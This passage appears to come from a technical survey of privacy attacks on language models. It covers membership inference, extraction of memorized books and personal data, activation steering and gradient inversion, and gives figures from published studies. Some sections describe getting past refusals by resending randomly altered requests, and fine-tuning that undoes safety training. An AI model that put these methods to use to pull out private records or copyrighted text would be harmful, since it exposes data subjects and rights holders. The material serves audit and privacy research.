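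The six published attacks did hardly any better. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, their AUCs lay between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. One of the six, MoPe, needs access to the weights because it measures how slight changes to them affect the loss. It identified 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% on the smallest model, but only 0.6% on the largest. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train LiRA's reference models, so their result is compatible with Hayes and colleagues' modest success.

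In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and later stages of training, using OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion weights and fully public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, and rejected any non-member that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Average scores rose from 0.56 at 1 billion weights to 0.60 at 13 billion, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

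Some data was much more exposed than average. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on curated sets of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition does not explain the gap, because problems that appeared once or twice in the training data were easier to detect than web pages that appeared nine times. Word counts also could not distinguish the maths problems in the training data from those outside it, so the signal came from the model. An attacker could therefore identify a small collection quite reliably even when the average across the training set is low.

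Shi and colleagues did not test attacks that read weights, activations or gradients, but they did test two that fine-tune the model, which an auditor might have permission to do. One had an AUC of 0.55, and the other lowered the AUC of the attacks it was meant to improve by 0.04 on average. They also deliberately mismatched the member and non-member groups, which moved AUCs by up to 0.42 in either direction, so a careless split can make real leakage undetectable or produce apparent leakage where there is none. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss test rose by 0.29 and that of the compression test fell by 0.31.

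Neither benchmark includes the attention attack, the gradient-step attack or LUMIA's probes, so it is unclear how much of their reported success would remain on matched texts.

The best evidence that internals help comes from models that handle both pictures and text. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, start with some examples that are known to be in the training data and some that are known not to be. Their attack, GradAudit, works as follows:

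1. Compute the gradient on each known example and cut it into slices, one for each row and column of the weight tables in the last few layers.
2. Average the members' gradients in each slice.
3. Discard the slices in which members are no closer to that average than non-members are.
4. Compute the gradient on the candidate, and measure how closely its direction matches the members' average in the remaining slices.

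In five of the seven experiments, members and non-members came from the same dataset. The table compares GradAudit with the best of nine attacks that used only the model's outputs.

| Model and data | Best AUC from outputs | AUC from gradients | Members found at 5% FPR, outputs | Members found at 5% FPR, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, everyday photographs | 0.556 | 0.872 | 6.9% | 49.2% |
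| PubmedCLIP, radiology images | 0.616 | 0.810 | 10.9% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2, everyday photographs | 0.513 | 0.637 | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on medical images | 0.588 | 0.801 | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on fashion images | 0.909 | 0.927 | 65.1% | 66.8% |

The gradients helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in the last. Part of the gain may come from the known examples, which most of the competing attacks did not use, and none of those attacks trained reference models as LiRA does. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the theoretical question of whether the loss is enough. This uncertainty may not matter much for an audit, because an auditor could often find known members in public datasets that the developer has acknowledged using.

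An attacker usually can't check whether membership inferences about a commercial model are correct. Zhu and colleagues estimated how many of 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films were in Qwen2-VL's training data. Their method gave 88%, and an attack based on token probabilities gave 51%. They take the difference to mean that older methods underestimate the use of copyrighted work, but they had no confirmed non-members to check either figure against.

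An ordinary user can approximate some of this access. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates word probabilities from many sampled continuations of a passage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) also offers a method for closed models. In such cases, direct access to token probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries needed. The effectiveness of the word-probability attack is harder to judge because its tests included WikiMIA and MIMIR.

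### Fine-tuned models

A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a general model may train it on only a few thousand private records, several times each. These records also come last in training, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training are the easiest to detect. Attacks therefore work much better on fine-tuned models, even without access to the model's internals.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the loss on each token before and after fine-tuning. Their attack slides short windows along the text and counts how many indicate membership. Averaging over the whole text works poorly because the loss falls sharply on a few technical terms that are common throughout the dataset, in members and non-members alike. Across eleven datasets, the window-based attack had an average AUC of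 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that places similar examples, or altered versions of the text itself, before the text and measures how much the model's predictions improve. They improve little for a text from the fine-tuning set, because the model has already learned most of what it can from it. The attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a set of medical conversations. On news articles and their summaries, it found 51.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 85% of the texts flagged at that rate would be members.

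Both attacks need token probabilities, and the first also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning. Where customers can see token probabilities and the original model is public, outsiders can run the same attacks, so giving an auditor the weights may add little exposure. If the public sees only text, letting an auditor read the loss could by itself account for much of the added exposure. Access to gradients can add more, as it did for the medical images in the table above, where the best output-based attack performed little better than guessing.

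A membership test can also look misleadingly strong when the non-member texts differ from the members. Even et al. fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. A loss test had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they were Biden titles left out of the fine-tuning.

### Whole datasets

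A signal too weak to show whether one text was in the training data can still show whether a collection was. Wu and Cao (2025) describe how dataset inference does this in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*. The attacker takes a suspect collection, such as a newspaper's archive, and a comparable collection that the developer certainly did not use, and scores every text with several membership tests. The attacker then trains a classifier on half of each collection to combine the scores, and checks on the other halves whether the suspect texts still score differently from the comparison texts.

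The gain from numbers is easy to calculate if the texts are independent and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Let d be the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and n the number of texts scored in each group. The strength of the evidence is

z = d · √(n/2)

Chance alone would produce a z of 4 or more about three times in 100,000.

| AUC on single texts | d | z with 100 texts | z with 1,000 texts | z with 10,000 texts |
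|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 25.3 |

A test with an AUC of 0.55 reveals almost nothing about one letter but gives strong evidence about a thousand articles, because small differences in score add up. Differences in style also add up. If the comparison articles are newer or cover other subjects, the attacker will find a large z even for a collection that the developer never used. Wu and Cao warn of false positives for this reason. A newspaper might compare its published articles with unpublished drafts from the same years, but an outside auditor would seldom have such material.

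Dataset inference mostly exposes the developer, by revealing which sources it used. It can also expose a person who contributed many texts, such as years of emails or a long series of clinic notes, even if no single text would be enough to expose them.

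## Extracting memorized text

Extraction makes the model write out training data that the attacker may never have seen, unlike a membership test, which requires the attacker to already have the text.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of memorization by what the attacker starts with. A passage is discoverably memorized if the model reproduces it when given the words that came before it in the training data. It is extractably memorized if someone without the training data can find some prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Discoverable memorization describes the worst case, and a developer can test for it with any document in the training set. Outsiders can test only with documents whose openings they have or can guess, such as a published novel or a form letter. Extractable memorization is closer to what a thief or a curious auditor could exploit, but it is harder to measure because failing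 to find a prompt does not show that none exists.

### Calculating the risk without generating text

The standard test for discoverable memorization takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer is a plain yes or no. Chatbots usually pick at random among the probable tokens, so the same prompt may bring out the training text on one attempt and something else on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how probable the exact passage is:

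p = P(t₁ | opening) × P(t₂ | opening, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | opening, t₁ … t₄₉)

Here t₁ to t₅₀ are the 50 tokens that actually follow the opening. To find p, the software runs the whole passage through the model once, without generating any text, and multiplies the probabilities the model gave to those 50 tokens. The result is the loss in another form, since p = e^(−50 × average loss on those tokens).

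The chance that at least one of n independent attempts produces the passage is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of extracting the text, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how many attempts other values of p require.

| Chance on one attempt (p) | Average probability per token | Attempts for at least a 50% chance | Attempts for at least a 95% chance |
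|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 97.9% | 2 | 7 |
| 14% | 96.1% | 5 | 20 |
| 1% | 91.2% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The first two rows are close to real cases, in which two sizes of Meta's first Llama model completed passages from *The Great Gatsby*. Even the last row requires a model to assign a surprisingly high probability to every word. Cooper and colleagues use 0.1% as their threshold for counting a passage as extracted. To check that a model can't reach it by luck, they ran the calculation on a novel published after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

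Exact matching misses copies that differ by a comma or a single word. A later paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), describes a *Gatsby* passage that one Llama model reproduced exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Counting two slightly different versions as well raised the total probability to 35.8%. When the researchers allowed for such small differences, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

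Reliably estimating the risk of near-copies by sampling takes about 100,000 attempts for a passage at the 0.1% threshold. The 2026 paper instead uses beam search, which extends several of the most probable continuations in parallel and drops the less probable ones at each step. This gives a lower bound on the risk with about as much computation as 20 sampling attempts.

Beam search also helps an attacker who controls how the model picks its tokens, because it searches for the most likely continuations. According to the 2025 paper, this often produces a near-exact copy of a passage with p = 0.1% in one attempt, whereas someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot has to wait for the passage to come up by chance. Access to token probabilities can thus save an auditor hundreds of queries without any change to the model.

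### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed that OpenAI's GPT-2, a large language model, would reproduce text from its training data. They used it to generate many texts, ranked them by signs of memorization and checked the highest-ranked ones. Two years later, Milad Nasr and co-authors extracted training text from ChatGPT, although its developer had trained it to hold conversations rather than continue documents. When they told it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes broke off and produced training text. The longest exact copy was just over 4,000 characters.

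Later work has recovered entire books. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Many of the models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. On average, the models had memorized little of it. About 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had memorized the most text, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

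The next table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. All three models were trained on both. Each figure is the share of the book in passages that the model has at least the stated chance of reproducing in one attempt.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
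| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These tests supply a new piece of the real book each time. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let beam search continue, with a little code to start each new chapter. The model wrote out the whole 304-page book, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting.

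Models memorize more of famous books than obscure ones largely because the web repeats so many quotations from the famous ones. The seven largest models, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain well-known quotations that appear on many websites. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete the Bible verses and the passage from a Barack Obama speech that appear in one of the test books.

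Larger models generally memorize more, but size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. Similarly, 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Developers' choices also matter, including whether they removed duplicate texts before training.

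Customers of commercial chatbots can't run beam search, but they can still recover a great deal. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They used only text replies and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent them randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. These are the best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

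| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results show how high the black-box baseline can be. Internal access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have added at most four percentage points to what a customer could already recover of this novel.

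### What internal access adds

A copy of the model from before safety training can help an auditor extract memorized text without an elaborate attack. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two public versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The version without safety training reproduced large parts of the test books, while the chat version reproduced very little. Fine-tuning the chat version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorized text, so safety training had hidden the text without removing it from the weights.

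Liu and colleagues did the same to the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned each model to expand a plot summary into a full passage, then gave it summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. They drew 100 replies per summary and measured the share of each book's words that appeared in a matching run of five words or more. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami alone, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors, with some runs of more than 460 words.

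Most of that 48.5% is weak evidence of memorization. Runs of five to nine words, many of which could be common phrases, made up about three-quarters of it, and runs of 50 words or more made up less than 6%. Some books were much more exposed than average. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Fine-tuning apparently has this effect because training a model again on text it has already seen makes it more likely to reproduce other text from the same period of training. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and were almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as Murakami's. Computer-generated stories, which were not in that data, had little effect.

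This doesn't show that an auditor with permission to fine-tune could extract more than a customer, because OpenAI and Google offered the fine-tuning through their ordinary APIs. Liu and colleagues also compared their results with plain requests, which are a weak black-box attack. Ahmed and colleagues had already recovered three-quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Permission to fine-tune adds more when the developer doesn't sell fine-tuning and the model's refusals hold up well against ordinary prompts.

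Other methods need the model's internals. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Someone with internal access can feed in vectors that match no real word and use gradients to adjust them until the model gets better at completing known training passages. Yang, Fok and Thing (2026) tried this in *CoSPED* on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model trained on the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens, the unaided model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 45.0% of the test passages. Ranking by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, raised this to 51.3%. The optimized vectors raised it to 65.2%.

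The vectors did 20 percentage points better than text replies and 14 points better than a method that needs only token probabilities. Part of this gain may come from how the attack searches for continuations. With a simpler version of the vectors, always picking the most probable token gave 58.7%, and beam search gave 64.5%.

The attack also assumes that the attacker has the true openings and a supply of other training passages to practise on. Lengthening the opening helped more than adding vectors. With 20 vectors, going from 50 to 100 tokens raised the success rate from 55.7% to 79.5%, while using 100 vectors with the 50-token opening raised it only to 64.5%. The test passages must have been unusually well memorized, since a far larger Llama model had memorized less than 1% of random book passages.

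An attacker with no training data at all can search for inputs that leave the model uncertain. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied the trick of asking a model to repeat one word. They found that Llama 2 70B produced training text only after a stretch of high entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and pᵤ is the probability of that token. H is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token and highest when it assigns every token the same probability. Ko and colleagues used gradients to find short, meaningless inputs that keep H high. They collected 500 replies per method and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from public collections of training text.

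| Model | Fragments of Wikipedia | Random tokens | Optimized inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 7.0% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.6% | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The optimized inputs did two to four times as well as the best simple prompts. However, each one takes up to 200 rounds of search, with 256 candidates per round, whereas random tokens require no search. On the two Llama models, an ordinary user could get about as many hits by sending twice as many random prompts, though perhaps not the same passages.

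Chat models were harder to attack. On the chat version of Llama 3 70B, random tokens succeeded 1.2% of the time. After Ko and colleagues weakened the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on questions paired with wrong answers, their optimized inputs succeeded 6.0% of the time. Allowing up to ten of the 50 tokens to differ raises this to 18.8%. Fine-tuning probably contributed more than optimizing the inputs did. On the chat version of Llama 2, after the same fine-tuning, random tokens succeeded 2.4% of the time and optimized inputs 3.0%, a difference of three replies in 500.

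### Steering a model towards personal data

Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is writing. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, use it to bring out personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and telephone numbers. Their method, UniLeak, requires the weights but no training data. It starts with 200,000 texts written by the model under attack. Software marks everything in them that looks like personal data, whether real or invented. Gradients then show how to build one vector for each layer that makes the marked words more probable. To use the vectors, the attacker adds them to the activations at the first token only:

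h(ℓ) → h(ℓ) + v(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and v(ℓ) is the vector for that layer. Adding them at every token produced gibberish.

The researchers tested three models, GPT-Neo 125M, Phi-2 and Llama3-8B, after fine-tuning each on one of two email collections. The Enron collection holds more than 500,000 messages belonging to 150 people, from an energy company whose internal emails became public after an investigation. The TREC collection holds 174,000 messages between members of the World Wide Web Consortium. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-2 for one pass over its emails and the other models for four. GPT-Neo had probably already been trained on some of the Enron emails, since they are also in the Pile, its pretraining dataset.

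To measure the gain from steering, Marchyok and colleagues added it to existing attacks. The best of these on Llama3-8B uses single-token prompts optimized on a small substitute model, so it doesn't need the target's weights. The table counts the different items from the fine-tuning emails that appeared in 200,000 generated texts.

| Personal data | Emails | Best prompts alone | Same prompts with steering | Change |
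|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Enron | 38,411 | 51,810 | +35% |
| Names | TREC | 8,071 | 7,419 | −8% |
| Email addresses | Enron | 11,140 | 12,186 | +9% |
| Email addresses | TREC | 3,840 | 273 | −93% |
| Telephone numbers | Enron | 4,078 | 4,766 | +17% |
| Telephone numbers | TREC | 901 | 981 | +9% |

Across all three models, steering improved on these prompts in 12 of 18 comparisons. On GPT-Neo the changes were mostly small, with Enron names rising only from 21,884 to 22,355. Even in the most successful case, prompts alone found three-quarters as many names as the steered attack. But the two attacks found partly different items, so an auditor who ran both would recover more than with either alone. On Phi-2, the steered prompts found at least 1,457 Enron email addresses that no other method did.

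Steering may simply make a model write more personal data of every kind. Marchyok and colleagues varied the share of marked items that were real, and a higher share did not consistently make the vectors more effective. A model that writes more names will match more of the real ones, especially common ones, and the counts don't show how many invented names came with them. A bare list of names also does little harm, because an attacker needs the text around a name, and some reason to believe it, to learn something damaging about a person.

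### Telling memories from inventions

Language models invent names, telephone numbers and diagnoses as fluently as they recall them. An attacker can check published text against a copy, and a long match is implausible as a coincidence. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words, and researchers attacking ChatGPT in 2023 counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text from the web. Private records usually have no public copy, and a telephone number is too short for a match to rule out coincidence.

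Savine (2024) explains in *AI Safety* that the usual approach is to generate many candidates and rank them by how likely they are to be memorized. The simplest ranking uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Like the simple loss test for membership, this ranking picks out text that is merely easy to predict, such as the short phrases that GPT-2 tended to repeat. Attackers therefore compare the perplexity with how far a compression program can shrink the text, or with a smaller model's perplexity on the same text.

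The best comparison for a fine-tuned model is often the model it was fine-tuned from. Suppose a hospital's fine-tuned model gives a sentence a perplexity of 1.2 and the original model gives it 1.3. The sentence is probably a stock phrase. If the hospital's model gives it 1.3 and the original gives it 40, the hospital's model almost certainly learned something in fine-tuning that made the sentence predictable, perhaps the sentence itself.

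These comparisons use token probabilities, which gives auditors an advantage over people who see only text. An ordinary user can partly make up for not seeing the probabilities by asking the same question many times. A memorized number with a probability of 14% will appear in about one reply in seven, while made-up numbers tend to vary. But a model can also repeat the same wrong guess.

Token probabilities are especially useful when the attacker knows the form of a secret, because they make it possible to score every candidate. Savine describes a measure called exposure, which researchers use by planting a made-up secret in the training data and seeing where the model ranks it:

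exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model assigns the true code the highest probability, the exposure is 13.3. If the true code ranks 100th, the exposure is 6.6, and an attacker who could try the model's 100 most probable codes would find it. A code the model had not memorized at all would rank near 5,000th on average, for an exposure of about 1.

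Ranking still leaves many mistakes. Suppose a fine-tuned model produces 10,000 candidate records, of which 500 are real. The window-based membership test described in the previous section found 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates it would flag 73 real records and 95 invented ones, so most of the flagged records would be invented. In practice the results could well be worse, because the false-positive rate was measured on texts the model had not written, while the invented records are the model's own output, to which it assigns high probability by construction.

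### Why personal facts are harder to extract than famous books

A famous novel is easier to extract from a model than a patient's letter, partly because the training data may contain thousands of quotations from the novel and only one copy of the letter. The attacker can also buy the novel, prompt the model with its first line and check the output against the book. Each recovered page then becomes the prompt for the next. With the letter, the attacker has no known opening to use and no way to check the output. To extract a telephone number that appears in one document, the attacker has to prompt the model with something close to the particular words that precede it.

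An attacker who supplies more of the surrounding text can extract passages that a shorter prompt would miss. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B using 50-token openings taken from the book, and nearly 80% using 800-token openings. The model had memorized much of the novel, but the shorter openings did not extract most of it. A low extraction rate for private letters may therefore mean only that the attacker knew too little about them.

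Rare text is harder to extract, but fine-tuning removes part of that protection, as it does with membership tests. Two of the three models in the steering experiment were trained on their emails four times. Phi-2 was trained on them only once, but it would still have processed many names and addresses repeatedly, because these recur across messages. The large counts in that experiment are therefore better evidence about models fine-tuned on private files than about a general model trained once on a private letter.

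The developer may also have given the auditor the surrounding text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) took models that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text and fine-tuned them on 10,000 Enron messages. They then gave the models the messages with the personal data blanked out, as a court or regulator might release them. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as they did when given only the openings of the messages. One of them, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of the email addresses.

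Ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, are also vulnerable. Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. It recovered more when the attacker generated several candidates for each blank and kept the one that best fitted the words after it. If a developer gives an auditor redacted training documents and access to the model, the auditor may therefore be able to undo the redaction.

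## Recovering inputs from gradients

A gradient can reveal far more of the data it was computed on than a loss or a reply can, because someone who also has the model's weights can often reconstruct those examples from it. Researchers call this gradient inversion and have mostly studied it in federated learning, where, for example, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital computes gradients on its own patients' records and sends only the gradients to a central server, whose operator may be able to reconstruct the records. An auditor who receives gradients that a developer computed on private data is in the same position as that operator.

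### Why a gradient contains its input

Take a single layer that turns an input x into an output y:

y = Wx + b

W is a table of weights, and b is a list of further adjustable numbers called biases, one for each output. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes as output yᵢ rises. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a tiny amount raises yᵢ by that amount times xⱼ, while raising the bias bᵢ raises yᵢ by the amount itself. The gradients are therefore

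∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = gᵢ

or, for the whole table at once, ∂ℓ/∂W = gxᵀ. Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by a single number, and the bias gradient supplies that number. If a row is (0.6, −0.3) and its bias entry is 0.3, division gives the input, (2, −1). The attacker needs only one row whose bias entry is not zero. In a deep network, the division returns whatever entered that particular layer, which is the original record only if the layer is the first.

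Training software normally averages the gradient over a batch, which mixes the inputs. Suppose the batch also contains the record (0, 3), for which gᵢ is 0.1. The averaged row is (0.3, 0), the averaged bias entry is 0.2, and division gives (1.5, 0), a mixture of three parts of the first record to one part of the second. Other rows mix the same two records in other proportions, so the attacker has to separate a few inputs from many different mixtures of them.

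### Searching for an input that fits

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed how to attack a whole network rather than one layer. The attacker has the weights and a gradient, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient that the model produces on them.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the real one.
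4. Adjust the dummy input and label to shrink the distance, leaving the weights alone, and return to step 2.

On four sets of small images, the dummy inputs ended up almost identical to the originals. For text, the attack adjusts the vectors that represent tokens, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. Zhu and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. Within 30 rounds, the attack had turned random words into three sentences from a conference website, with few errors.

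Zhu and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They used networks with random weights instead of trained ones, and they replaced some components of the image networks because the search needs a smooth gradient. Larger batches took more rounds. The average gradient is the same whatever order the records come in, so a batch of N records has N! equally good solutions, and the search can move back and forth between them. They reduced this problem by adjusting one record at a time.

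*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier improvements in recovering images. Jonas Geiping and co-authors matched the direction of the gradients instead of their distance, which made it feasible to recover larger images. Hongxu Yin and co-authors used the running averages that many image networks keep about their training data. Both attacks assumed that these averages stay fixed, but in ordinary training they change with every batch. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that this change defeats both attacks, but they recovered some medical images by estimating the averages as well. Recovery became harder as a hospital used more images, larger batches or more training steps before sending its update.

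Text posed a further difficulty, because a search over continuous numbers can settle on a value between two words. LAMP, one of the methods described in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), alternates the search with random changes to the words and uses a second language model to favour plausible sentences. In later tests on GPT-2, its word-overlap score was 73 out of 100 for a single short sentence but only 9 for a batch of eight.

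### Exact recovery from language models

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) relies on text being made of tokens from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has about 50,000 tokens, few enough for an attacker to test every one against the gradient.

The attack uses the query weights, one of the weight tables in each attention layer. Let Z be a table of the vectors entering the layer, with one row per token, and let Q be the result of multiplying Z by the query weights W_Q. The gradient is

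∂ℓ/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Q

The gradient is the one-layer formula summed over all the tokens, so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the number of entries in each token vector), the columns' span (all the vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them) covers only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Under mild conditions, the span contains the vectors of tokens in the batch and almost certainly excludes those of other tokens.

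Suppose each vector has three numbers and the gradient's columns are all combinations of (2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The second and third numbers are equal in every such combination, so the text could have contained a token with the vector (0, 1, 1) but not one with the vector (0, 1, 0).

DAGER applies this test in two stages. It first checks every token in the vocabulary, at every position, against the gradient from the first attention layer. It then builds each text from left to right out of the tokens that passed, checking each extension against the gradient from the second layer. The vectors entering the second layer also depend on the preceding tokens, so a text with the right words in the wrong order fails. In one experiment on GPT-2 with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first stage cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 real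 ones.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for batches of sentences from film reviews. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the reconstruction and the original share, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Hidden dimension | 16 sentences | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

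The attack on GPT-2 fails once the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, because the gradient's columns then span the whole space and every token passes the attack's test. Larger models have larger hidden dimensions, so their gradients expose more text, though the largest batches took more than two hours each on Llama 2. Length alone does not prevent recovery. In a single experiment on a human-rights court document, DAGER recovered all 512 tokens from a GPT-2 gradient.

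Models such as BERT are harder to attack because every token affects every other, so the attacker can't build the text from left to right. DAGER scored only 37.1 on eight film-review sentences against this type of model.

### Larger batches and noisy gradients

Two attacks published in 2026 weaken the protection that batches and noise seemed to offer. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the span test to rank tokens rather than to strictly pass or fail them. The attack assembles many candidate sentences from the top-ranked tokens with help from a language model, and computes each candidate's gradient. It then looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one.

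They tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Here the score is ROUGE-L, which also takes account of word order:

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

Sixteen such reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's hidden dimension, so the limit that stopped DAGER on GPT-2 isn't absolute. Li and Li report that some meaningful text was recoverable even with 128 reviews in the batch.

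*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses noise in the gradients. DAGER accepts a token only if its distance from the span is below a threshold, so a slight disturbance of the gradient can make it reject the right tokens. TIGER instead adjusts a vector until it lies as close as possible to the spans from the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest token. The tests used 16-token texts and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. The columns give the standard deviation of the random noise added to every number in the gradient, and the scores are ROUGE-1.

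| Attack | Texts in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | 1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIGER | 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| DAGER | 8 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIGER | 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

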